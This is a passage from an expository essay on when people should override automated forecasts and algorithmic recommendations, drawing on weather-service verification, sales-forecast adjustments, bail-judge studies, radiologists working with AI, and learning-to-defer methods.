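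That answer covers only the cases where the models agree. Suppose that three models predict a peak wind of 20 knots and two predict 60. The average is 36 knots, which none of them predicts. Wolyn's 2014 results support the forecasters here, because the blends had the lowest average errors but did not adequately represent how variable the weather is, especially at longer ranges. The results don't justify replacing the 36 with 60, though, since most of the models predict 20. Wolyn proposed giving users a range of possible forecasts with probabilities, which here would mean telling them there is perhaps a 40% chance of a damaging wind.

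Some forecasters also preferred to show one detailed and physically realistic scenario instead of a blurred average. E. Short (2020) studied how such realism affects the accuracy of Australian wind forecasts, which forecasters often edit to better represent the sea breeze and the daily mixing of air near the ground. According to a summary by CLEX, an Australian research centre for climate extremes, the official edited forecasts generally had larger errors in the daily cycle of the wind than unedited model output, both at single weather stations and across individual cities. When averaged along a whole state's coastline, the edited forecasts occasionally had smaller errors.

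CLEX explains the conflict with dice. Suppose one die stands for the weather and another for a realistic forecast of it, while a ball marked 3.6 gives that number on every roll. The second die has the same odds as the first but differs from it by 1.94 on average, while the ball differs by only 1.5. (CLEX gives lower figures for both, but the ball's error is still smaller.) Over many rolls, though, the second die averages 3.5, as the weather does, while the ball averages 3.6 and never produces a 1 or a 6.

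So the study doesn't prove that sea-breeze edits are useless. Someone planning for the wind at one harbour would do better without them, at least for the daily cycle, but the realistic pattern may be valuable to someone studying how sea breezes clear pollution from a region. An office has to decide which of these users its forecast serves before it can write a rule about the edit.

Some US forecasters also objected to the observations used as the truth. The blend there is corrected and checked against an analysis that merges many observation networks with a weather model, and they complained that this analysis damped the readings from airport stations. Just and Foley reply that many airports are more open and windier than the places where people live. The Bureau's decision to use station readings seems the better response, since forecasters who reject the measurements have no reason to accept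 a rule based on them.

Forecasters also worried that a new model run would overwrite their edits. *Edit Retention for the "ForecastBuilder" Process* (Gibson and Leach, 2019) describes a tool that lets forecasters mark individual maps to keep when new model data arrive. Any override scheme whose default output is regularly refreshed needs a similar tool, or staff will repeat the same edit several times a day. Staff also need a way to remove the mark, because an edit that made sense on Monday may be worse than Tuesday's draft.

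The last objection was personal, as some forecasters felt "automated out of a job", and giving up the maps felt like giving up the work they had dreamed of doing. Just and Foley answer that the growing demand for advice on weather impacts makes forecasters more necessary than ever. Their answer addresses the fear of unemployment better than the loss of a craft.

### What the Bureau's results call for

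The Bureau's measurements point to different actions for different case types. Loveday and colleagues report these results in their account of the Jive verification system:

| Forecast | Period | Measure | Finding | Action it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Northern Territory | May to September 2016 | Accuracy in lead days | Edits made forecasts worse; mostly leaving the draft alone later gained more than one lead day at short range | Leave |
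| Wind, southwestern Western Australia | June to August 2023 | Mean squared error | Corrections gained roughly one to two lead days at short range | Correct by formula |
| Daily chance of rain | Example from December 2021 to February 2022, inland Australia | Brier score | Recalibration gained half to one lead day | Correct by formula |
| Extreme maximum temperature, Australia | December 2019 to February 2020 | Threshold-weighted squared error | Edits gained about one lead day at short range; ordinary squared error showed no such gain | Edit |
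| Wind at high mountain peaks | December 2017 to February 2018 | Mean squared error | Forecasters improved significantly on the draft | Copy the edit into the automation |

A gain of one or two lead days is large. Loveday and colleagues compare it with the historical improvement in computer weather models, about one lead day per decade.

In the southwest, the automated wind forecasts were consistently too low. Investigators traced this to other organisations' weather stations, which had wind gauges at non-standard heights. Their readings had distorted the map of past winds that the Bureau used to calibrate its automated forecasts. Forecasters then used the size of the bias shown on the verification dashboards to correct it systematically. The evaluation compared the complete official forecast with the complete automated one, so the measured gain includes anything else forecasters did well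 that winter. But the error had a known cause and a consistent direction, so the correction is the most likely explanation for most of the gain.

A little algebra shows why correcting a consistent error can help so much. Let $b$ be the average error of a forecast and $v$ the variance of its errors around that average. Then

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + v$$

Suppose wind forecasts are 3 knots too low on average and have a mean squared error of 25. Adding 3 knots to every forecast removes the $b^2$ term, which is 9, and leaves 16. This correction doesn't require knowing which days will have the largest errors.

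The same formula shows that a fixed correction does harm once the real bias falls below half the correction. If the bias shrinks to 1 knot, the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of 17, but adding 3 knots makes the forecast 2 knots too high and raises the error to 20. An office should therefore test a correction on a later period than the one it used to calculate it.

The rain forecasts had a similar fault. Their automated probabilities were too low. Forecasters used past results to choose settings for a tool that maps each stated probability to a new one, using straight lines between chosen points. They chose different settings for different areas. Suppose it rained on 30% of the days when the automated forecast gave a 20% chance, and on 80% of the days when it gave 60%. The tool would then change 20% to 30% and 60% to 80%. A probability of 40%, halfway between the two points,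 would become 55%. The Brier score used to measure the gain is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0.

Extreme heat needs a different rule, because forecasters' advantage came from judgement about particular days. Their clear gains came one to three days ahead, a range that overlaps with the Australian procedure's by only one day. The corrections to southwestern winds also helped most at short range. These results support the Bureau's decision to restrict edits first in the later part of the forecast, but they are also a reason for caution about extending the restrictions to tomorrow's weather.

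The results for fire danger are more mixed. Loveday and colleagues compared official and automated forecasts in 2019 by their relative economic value, which measures how much someone gains by acting on a forecast, given what a needless precaution and a missed event would cost them. Initial results suggested the automated forecasts were good on days well below the warning thresholds and might be enough to decide whether to carry out a planned burn. The official forecasts were generally better at distinguishing days above a warning threshold from days below it. The researchers concluded that the uncalibrated automated forecasts would be a poor basis for declaring a fire ban.

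A sensible rule would therefore keep the automated forecast when fire danger is low and send days near a warning threshold to a forecaster. It is uncertain how long those days will need a forecaster. Some of the forecasters' advantage may come from the mismatch between peak and on-the-hour values, which a better-defined automated forecast could remove.

### The parts of a usable rule

A forecaster on shift needs to know whether a rule applies and what it allows, and the office needs to check later whether anyone followed it and whether it helped. The Australian and US procedures suggest that a written rule can cover these needs in six parts. The table shows how an office might use those parts to write three of the Bureau's findings as rules. The wording is illustrative and not the Bureau's own.

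| Part | Northern Territory temperature | Southwestern wind | Extreme heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case type | Dry season, any day ahead | Winter, listed districts, any day ahead | One to three days ahead; the draft or any major model exceeds the local 97th percentile |
| Known fault | None that past edits have improved | Too low, because of gauges at non-standard heights | Less accurate than forecasters on extremes |
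| Allowed action | Leave | Correct by the current published amount | Edit |
| Impact test | Exception only if the draft would give a dangerous public message | None | People or active fires in the area |
| Log | Reason for any exception | Amount and date applied | Draft, edit, time and reason |
| Owner | Regional forecasting manager | Team that maintains the draft | Head of the heat warning service |

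The case type in the heat rule includes other models as a trigger, to catch extremes missing from the draft. The forecast itself also needs a clear definition before anyone can write a rule about it. Price and Foley found in *How thunderstorms appear in weather forecasts* that the Bureau's thunderstorm categories lacked clear definitions in the summer of 2020–21. Tasmania's office issued the lowest thunderstorm category eleven times as often as the next one up, while Western Australia's did almost the reverse. A forecast of "possible thunderstorm" for the next day meant about a 20% chance in temperate areas and 37% in the tropics. Without a stated meaning for such a forecast, nobody could tell whether forecasters were improving it.

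Knowing about a fault is most useful when the office also knows its cause, because staff can then tell when it is likely to recur. Manikin and Rudack describe one such fault in the US blend. For temperature and some other quantities, the blend corrects each model for its errors over roughly the previous 60 to 120 days. When the first heatwave of the season arrives, the correction still reflects late winter and spring, and it can make an already hot forecast even hotter. Before the heatwave, an office could write a rule telling forecasters to check whether the correction has raised the forecast and to compare the forecast with the uncorrected models. The office should still measure whether forecasters' changes help, because they may know about a fault and still correct it by the wrong amount.

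The allowed action should be specific enough that two people would do the same thing, unless the rule deliberately calls for judgement. A Bureau rule from the summer of 2022–23 was this specific. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) reports that forecasters raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% over most of the tropics whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%. If the chance of thunderstorms was 12%, they would raise it to 30% when the chance of rain was 35%, but leave it at 12% when the chance of rain was 33%.

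The rule is precise, but that doesn't make it good. It put a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast, and it could contradict the outlook that the Bureau's specialists had issued to emergency services that morning. The automated guidance already predicted thunderstorms too often over the tropical seas north of Australia, and a rule that can only raise probabilities can't correct that. If the office wants more icons, it could lower the probability at which an icon appears and leave the forecast probabilities unchanged.

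When someone has to edit each case by hand, an impact test is necessary to save their time for the cases that matter. A formula that corrects a whole region in one step takes little time, so the office can apply it on quiet days as well.

The log should include edits that break the rules as well as permitted ones, whether or not they improved the forecast. If forecasters keep breaking a rule for the same reason and verification shows that they are right, the office has found a new type of case. If they are wrong, the office can use the log to see what to explain to them.

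The owner reads the log, checks the results and has the authority to change or withdraw the rule. In the Central Region, the joint team did much of this work, and it continued long after its planned end in September 2009. If a rule has no owner, people may go on correcting for a fault that no longer exists.

### Moving a useful edit into the automation

If forecasters repeatedly make the same successful edit, the best rule may be a temporary one that lets them keep making it until it can be automated. The Bureau's dashboards showed that forecasters were significantly improving the automated wind forecasts at high mountain peaks. Loveday and colleagues interviewed the forecasters about their techniques and then automated them. They ran the automated techniques on past forecasts from the summer of 2017–18 and compared the results with both the old automated forecasts and the official ones.

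The new version had smaller errors than the old automation, so the Bureau built the techniques into its automated forecasts. The new version also beat the official forecasts for five to seven days ahead, which were made by the people whose techniques it copied. Loveday and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since software applies a technique at every range while forecasters may not have time to.

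Forecasters around the Great Lakes have similarly gone from editing maps by hand to using an automatic correction. Cold air crossing a warm lake can produce heavy snow in narrow bands, which many weather models are too coarse to represent well. Two meteorologists at the office in Gaylord, Michigan, had developed a score for the potential of such snow, based on temperature, humidity and wind speed in the lower atmosphere. Titus describes how developers used this score in the correction. The wind direction determines which areas the correction covers, and linear formulas convert the score into a chance and amount of precipitation.

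The correction, which began as local knowledge and became a regional tool, greatly reduced the time forecasters spent editing the later days, although Titus says plenty of room for improvement remained. The next version of the national blend was due to take over the task.

The Great Lakes and mountain examples suggest that an office can copy an edit only if forecasters can describe what they do and the software has the information they use. The mountain wind edits met both conditions. The October 2019 thunderstorm edit would be harder to copy, because it depended on where fires were burning and on how emergency services might read the forecast. Even so, Sturrock and Griffiths expected better forecasts of thunderstorm probability to reduce the need for such edits.

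Before making the change, the office should test the automated edit on cases not used to design it, and compare the results with both the old draft and the forecasters' version. The upgrade is worth installing if it beats the old draft, but forecasters can stop editing only if it does at least as well as their version. If it does worse than their version at some ranges, the office can keep the rule for those ranges only.

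The office should withdraw the old rule on the day the upgrade goes live. If forecasters have been raising mountain winds by 20% and the new automation does the same, anyone who still follows the old rule will end up with a figure 44% above the original. The same risk arises when an office replaces its whole guidance system. *Enhancing NWP post-processing with IMPROVER* (Owen, Abellan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bureau has been replacing its system with software called IMPROVER.

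## Leaving the choice to the person on the spot

A written rule covers only the faults and exceptions that its writers thought of. The case for discretion is that the person on shift sometimes has information that neither the system nor the rule's writers had, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. If a sales planner hears that a competitor's factory has burned down, it would be foolish to make the planner issue the default forecast anyway.

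But people with discretion also change outputs when they have no special knowledge, and those changes can do more harm than the well-informed ones do good. Several professions have kept records of the results.

### When a change helps

Let $r$ be the correction that the default output needs, meaning the outcome minus the default output. If the person changes the output by $d$, the remaining error is $r - d$. The change helps if this is smaller in size than the original error:

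$$(r-d)^2 < r^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d^2 < 2rd$$

For an upward change, dividing by $2d$ gives $r > d/2$. For a downward change the same step gives $r < d/2$, with both numbers negative. So a change helps only if the needed correction has the same sign as the change and is more than half as large.

Suppose the system forecasts 20°C and a forecaster raises this to 24°C. If the temperature reaches 23°C, the needed correction was 3 degrees, more than half of the 4-degree adjustment, and the error falls from 3 degrees to 1. If the temperature reaches only 21°C, the error rises from 1 degree to 3. In the second case, the forecaster was right that the day would be warmer than the system predicted but still made the forecast worse. People who judge their edits by whether they moved in the right direction will therefore overrate them.

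In a task with two possible answers, an override reverses the answer. If a person overrides a share $q$ of all cases, and the system was wrong in a share $p$ of those, accuracy changes by $q(2p-1)$, so it improves only if the system was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Someone who overrides 100 cases and is right in 40 of them corrects 40 errors and creates 60. This threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a missed disease does four times as much harm as a false alarm, changing "healthy" to "ill" reduces total harm if the system is wrong in more than a fifth of such cases.

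### Why small changes are often noise

Nobody knows $r$ in advance, so a person's change is a mixture. Write it as $d = k + n$, where $k$ is the correction that the person's extra information justifies and $n$ is noise, such as a reaction to yesterday's error. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to everything else, the average reduction in squared error is

$$E[k^2] - E[n^2]$$

People improve on the system only if their knowledge is larger, in this sense, than their noise.

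A forecaster might edit the temperature forecast on ten days. On nine of them the forecaster has no extra information and moves the forecast by one degree on a hunch. Each of these edits adds 1 to the expected squared error. On the tenth day the forecaster has information that justifies a change of six degrees, but misjudges it by one and changes the forecast by five or seven. That edit reduces the expected squared error by 36 − 1 = 35. Together, the ten edits reduce the total expected squared error by 35 − 9 = 26, while editing only on the tenth day would have reduced it by 35.

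Small changes tend to be noisier because people with strong evidence usually make large ones. But a large change made for a bad reason does the most damage. A one-degree edit can't add more than one degree to the error, so the main drawback of pointless small edits may be the time they take.

### The record at the US Weather Prediction Center

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared years of edited forecasts with automated ones. For temperature, the automated forecasts came from MOS, a standard product that turns the output of a US weather model, the GFS, into local forecasts. Forecasters often made small changes to MOS, which improved on it by about 5%. They rarely made changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C), but when they did, the improvement was close to 15%.

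Newer data probably doesn't explain the gain. In a separate comparison covering 2007 to 2012, the forecasters' preliminary forecast had errors 4% to 5% smaller than those of a MOS forecast issued four hours later.

The researchers judged rain forecasts by the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Over two decades, forecasters predicting at least an inch of rain over the next forecast day scored 20% to 40% higher than two US models, the NAM and the GFS, and 5% to 15% higher than the main European model. At the rate the GFS was improving, it would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters.

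These results favor discretion, but they depend on what the forecasters were compared with. Novak and colleagues also tested ensemble guidance, which combines many model runs, after correcting it for typical errors and adding local detail. In 2012 the forecasters did no better than the best of this guidance at predicting an inch of rain one or three days ahead, or three inches one day ahead. The corrected European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters at predicting maximum temperature five to seven days ahead.

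The 15% gain from large changes is therefore hard to interpret. Forecasters could see other models besides MOS, and some of their large changes may have moved the forecast towards a better model. An office can get that part of the gain by replacing its default output with the better model's. It should do this before measuring how much its forecasters' judgement adds, because even poor judgement may look valuable when compared with a weak default.

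The comparison with the best guidance covered only two years and two kinds of weather, and an average can hide a forecaster's success in predicting a rare killing frost. The researchers advised starting from the most accurate guidance available and encouraging changes only when confidence is high.

### Changes to sales forecasts

Companies often forecast demand for each product with simple software, and planners then adjust the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

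An earlier working paper on the same four companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), lets us apply the half-the-change condition. It divides the adjustments into those that went the right way but stopped short of the outcome, those that went the right way but overshot it, and those that went the wrong way. Adjustments that stopped short must have helped, those that overshot helped only if the needed correction was more than half the size of the adjustment, and those that went the wrong way must have done harm. The last column gives the resulting range.

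| Adjustments | Stopped short | Overshot | Wrong way | Share that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 34% to 66% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 47% to 72% |
| Retailer, upward | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% | 17% to 49% |
| Retailer, downward | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 46% to 80% |

Most of the retailer's upward adjustments made the forecast worse, regardless of how the overshoots are divided. By a simple count, the retailer would have done better to ban upward adjustments.

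Small upward adjustments were also in the right direction less often than large ones. Manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 55% of upward adjustments below the median size and 74% of larger ones. For the retailer the figures were 36% and 61%, so its planners did worse than chance on small increases.

Optimism is the most likely explanation for the difference between increases and decreases. Planners expect a promotion to succeed, and their colleagues in sales want enough stock. Some planners may also confuse a sales forecast with a demand plan. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues), an editors' survey of recent research, mentions a study in which forecasters overestimated sales for this reason. A company that wants spare stock should add it openly, after making the forecast.

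Part of the gap may come from how the error is measured. The working paper reports that upward adjustments by the manufacturers raised the average error from 29% to 40% of actual sales, while the median error fell slightly. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by several hundred percent, so a few failed promotions can dominate the average. The counts in the table don't have this problem, and they still favour decreases.

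Newer evidence is less encouraging about what planners know. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products. Large decreases again did well and increases did badly. The main reason to let planners adjust forecasts is that they may have relevant information the algorithm lacks, but there was only weak evidence that they used such information effectively. Instead, they seemed to react to cues with little or no bearing on demand.

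### Judges who override a recommendation

Bail decisions are a harder test, because a mistake can free a dangerous person or jail a harmless one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

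As in the Wisconsin bail study, nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on cases being assigned more or less at random to lenient and strict judges. Take all the defendants below some risk score. Suppose that judges who release 80% of them see misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge couldn't look accurate just by being strict.

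The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The two groups apparently differed in how they used other facts. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, which is noise in the sense of the formula above.

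The argument from private knowledge is correct for a small minority of these judges. The rest had access to the same kind of knowledge and did worse by trying to use it. The estimates depend on the extrapolation, but the researchers got similar results with several versions of it and with different definitions of misconduct.

Outside pressure changed how often judges followed an algorithm's recommendations but did not improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

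### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

People can also override a system too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they act on a mistaken recommendation. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes.

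*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) looks for automation bias among staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs, often by replacing a family's history with zeros. The researchers recalculated the scores, which gave them an unusual chance to check what staff had done when the score on the screen was wrong.

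The staff had noticed many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The results supported their judgment, as more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

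Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool labelled the cases it scored as riskiest as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff were more sceptical of mistaken labels, but still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. At most lower scores, they showed no clear sign of recognising overestimates.

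These results don't contradict the findings about judges, because De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people noticed that a system had broken down, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether people could beat one that was working. The hotline staff also had the information the tool had lost, since they could hear the call and look up the family's correct records, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well, a question related to the wider problem of people losing skills they no longer practise.

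Discretion therefore helps protect against glaring faults, provided that people can still check the facts for themselves. A reviewer who saw only the system's summary could not have noticed the missing history.

### Radiologists and double counting

Even well-informed experts can do a poor job of combining their knowledge with a system's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI system's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

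The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates towards the system's. The predictions improved their diagnoses when the system was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the system lacked, but they couldn't combine it properly with the system's predictions.

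The researchers identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, an error called automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of disease from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist notices the shadow and reaches 80%, then sees that the AI system also gives 80%. If the system's prediction is based on the same shadow, the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as a second piece of evidence would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

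According to the researchers' model, automation neglect alone would only reduce the benefit of seeing the system's output, but double counting can make the output harmful. They concluded that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI system alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on AI recommendations, so the evidence for it does not come only from these radiologists.

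Radiologists may learn to use an AI system over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the study, and patient mortality didn't change.

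The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had less time to disagree, since time pressure is a known cause of automation bias. To find out which, an office has to check whether the system was wrong in the cases that people overrode and in a sample of those they left alone, because the number of overrides alone is consistent with both explanations.

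The wording of the default output may affect people's choices, apart from any information in it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. An organisation that wants independent judgement could show a probability without a recommendation.

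### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, which counts as discretion here. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales.

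People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Vendors tend to quote the comparison with people alone, which can't justify letting people decide when to override the system. A weak reviewer who copies most of a strong system's answers will do much better than they would alone, while still making the final answers worse than the system's own.

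The result depended strongly on which side was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI system was better, adding people cost 0.54 compared with the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI system alone | Person with AI system |
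|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people's overrides must have been wrong more often than right. If they reversed 20 of every 100 answers, for instance, they fixed 8 mistakes and introduced 12.

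This suggests that an office without detailed records can, as a rough guide, allow broad discretion where its people are clearly better than the system and restrict it where the system is clearly better. The guide will be wrong for some types of case because it relies on overall accuracy.

The average may also have depended on when researchers did the studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. If better systems or better designs had removed the loss, later studies should also find no loss.

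Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system, the combination still did worse, with an effect size of 0.35. Combinations did better when people and the AI system divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks, though other differences between the studies could explain this. The researchers checked only a small amount of the agents' work themselves.

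There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes successful collaboration to actively questioning the model, checking its errors and relying on it to the right degree. But GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. As the default output improves, there are fewer errors to find, so people have to override more selectively to keep being right in over half of their overrides.

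### Limits that make discretion safer

An office that leaves the choice to its staff can still discourage the changes most likely to do harm. For numerical outputs, the simplest way is to set a minimum size for changes. The office can group past changes by size, calculate the average gain in each group, and set the minimum at the size where the gain starts to justify the time spent making the change. It should do this separately for increases and decreases, as the sales forecasts show.

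A minimum needs an exception for small changes that affect what people do. Changing a forecast from 1°C to −1°C may lead a farmer to protect a crop that would otherwise be lost. The office should also look for changes of exactly the minimum size. If the minimum is three degrees, a forecaster who thinks the system is one degree too low may add three to get the edit accepted. If the forecaster is right, the forecast goes from one degree too low to two degrees too high.

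The office could also apply only part of each change planners make. Suppose past records show that when planners raise a forecast by 10 units, the needed correction averages 4. Compared with leaving the forecast unchanged, applying all 10 units increases the expected squared error by 20, while applying 4 reduces it by 16. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. The office would have to recalculate the fraction it applies regularly, since planners who know that it shrinks their changes may start to exaggerate them.

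A written reason is useful for every kind of output, including yes-or-no decisions, where limits on the size of an override can't apply. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology already requires one for edits to its forecasts for later days. A good reason includes a specific fact, such as "the fire crew reports that the wind has turned" rather than "looks too low", and whether the system had that fact. The office can then score overrides by type of reason to find out which kinds of private knowledge improve on the system's output.

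The form should take seconds to complete. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations working partly by making some decisions harder on the judge, and a burdensome form could discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. Requiring a supervisor's approval limits overrides more strongly, and makes most sense where a wrong override does much more harm than a wrong default.

Finally, people need to see the results of their own overrides, because an office-wide average can hide both the best and the worst judges. When overrides change a number, each person's report should show how often the needed correction was more than half the change and how much the person gained or lost overall, with increases and decreases listed separately.

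Individual results are noisy, though. The 62 bail judges averaged about 610 cases each over more than three years, or about 110 overrides each at the average override rate. Even if the court could observe every outcome, a judge whose overrides were no better than a coin toss could easily appear to be right anywhere from 41% to 59% of the time. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well a particular judge performs. An office should therefore be slow to rank its staff and combine results from several periods or similar case types before it takes discretion away from anyone.

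Feedback may also fail to change behaviour. In an experiment described in a working paper by Fildes and colleagues, people kept making unnecessary adjustments even though the screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. The Northern Territory forecasters stopped their harmful temperature edits after seeing the results, but they and their managers had agreed to do so. An office should decide in advance what it will do about someone with a consistently poor record, such as allowing them to make only large changes with a checkable reason.

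## Learning a deferral policy from data

The chest X-ray experiment suggested that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI system alone. A deferral policy can be trained on past cases to divide new ones between them, without anyone defining case types first.

### The classifier, the rejector and the joint loss

The classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a label $h(x)$, such as "benign". The rejector takes the same input and returns $r(x)=0$ if the classifier should answer or $r(x)=1$ if the person should. Researchers usually call this person the expert, even when the task needs no special training, such as telling frogs from horses in small pictures.

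Each past case used for training consists of the input $x$, the correct answer $y$ and the answer $m$ that the person gave. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, combine the mistakes of the classifier and the person in a single loss:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\big(\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]+c(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases, and $c(x)$ is the cost of the person's time, again as a fraction of one error.

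The loss depends only on the classifier's answer when the rejector keeps a case, and only on the person's answer and time when it defers. The classifier can therefore be very inaccurate on deferred cases without raising the loss. This lets it specialise in the other cases, but it is a problem when the person is unavailable and the classifier has to handle the deferred ones too.

### The best rule

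Take a single input $x$. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that label $k$ is correct, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the person gets this input right. If the classifier answers, it should give the likeliest label, and its expected loss is $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$. If the person answers, the expected loss is $1-a(x)+c(x)$. Deferring is at least as good when the second figure is no larger than the first, which rearranges to

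$$a(x)-c(x)\;\geq\;\max_k \eta_k(x)$$

The system should defer when the person's chance of being right, minus the penalty for asking, is at least the classifier's highest class probability. If staff time is unlimited, deferring one case doesn't affect the others, so the rule that is best for each input is also best overall.

Chow's rule considers only the system's confidence and rejects an input when that confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that this amounts to assuming the person is equally accurate on every input.

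### Comparing two separate estimates

The most direct way to apply the rule is to estimate each side with its own model. The first model is an ordinary classifier, and its highest probability is the right-hand side. To build the second, an engineer marks each past case 1 if the person was right and 0 if not, and trains a model to predict the mark. The rejector compares the two numbers. Raghu and colleagues proposed this approach, which lets the engineer check each estimate separately and replace only the second model if the staff change.

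Its weakness is that the classifier learns without regard to which cases the person will take. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases. The person labels every case in the larger group correctly, but the pattern there is too complicated for a simple classifier. A straight line separates the labels in the smaller group. A classifier limited to straight lines and trained on all the cases will fit neither group well. It would do better to ignore the larger group and fit its line to the smaller one.

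In 200 simulated variations of this problem, training the classifier and rejector together made the combined system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate estimates, but only when the classifier got no credit for learning cases the person already had right. With full or half credit, joint training did no better than separate estimates.

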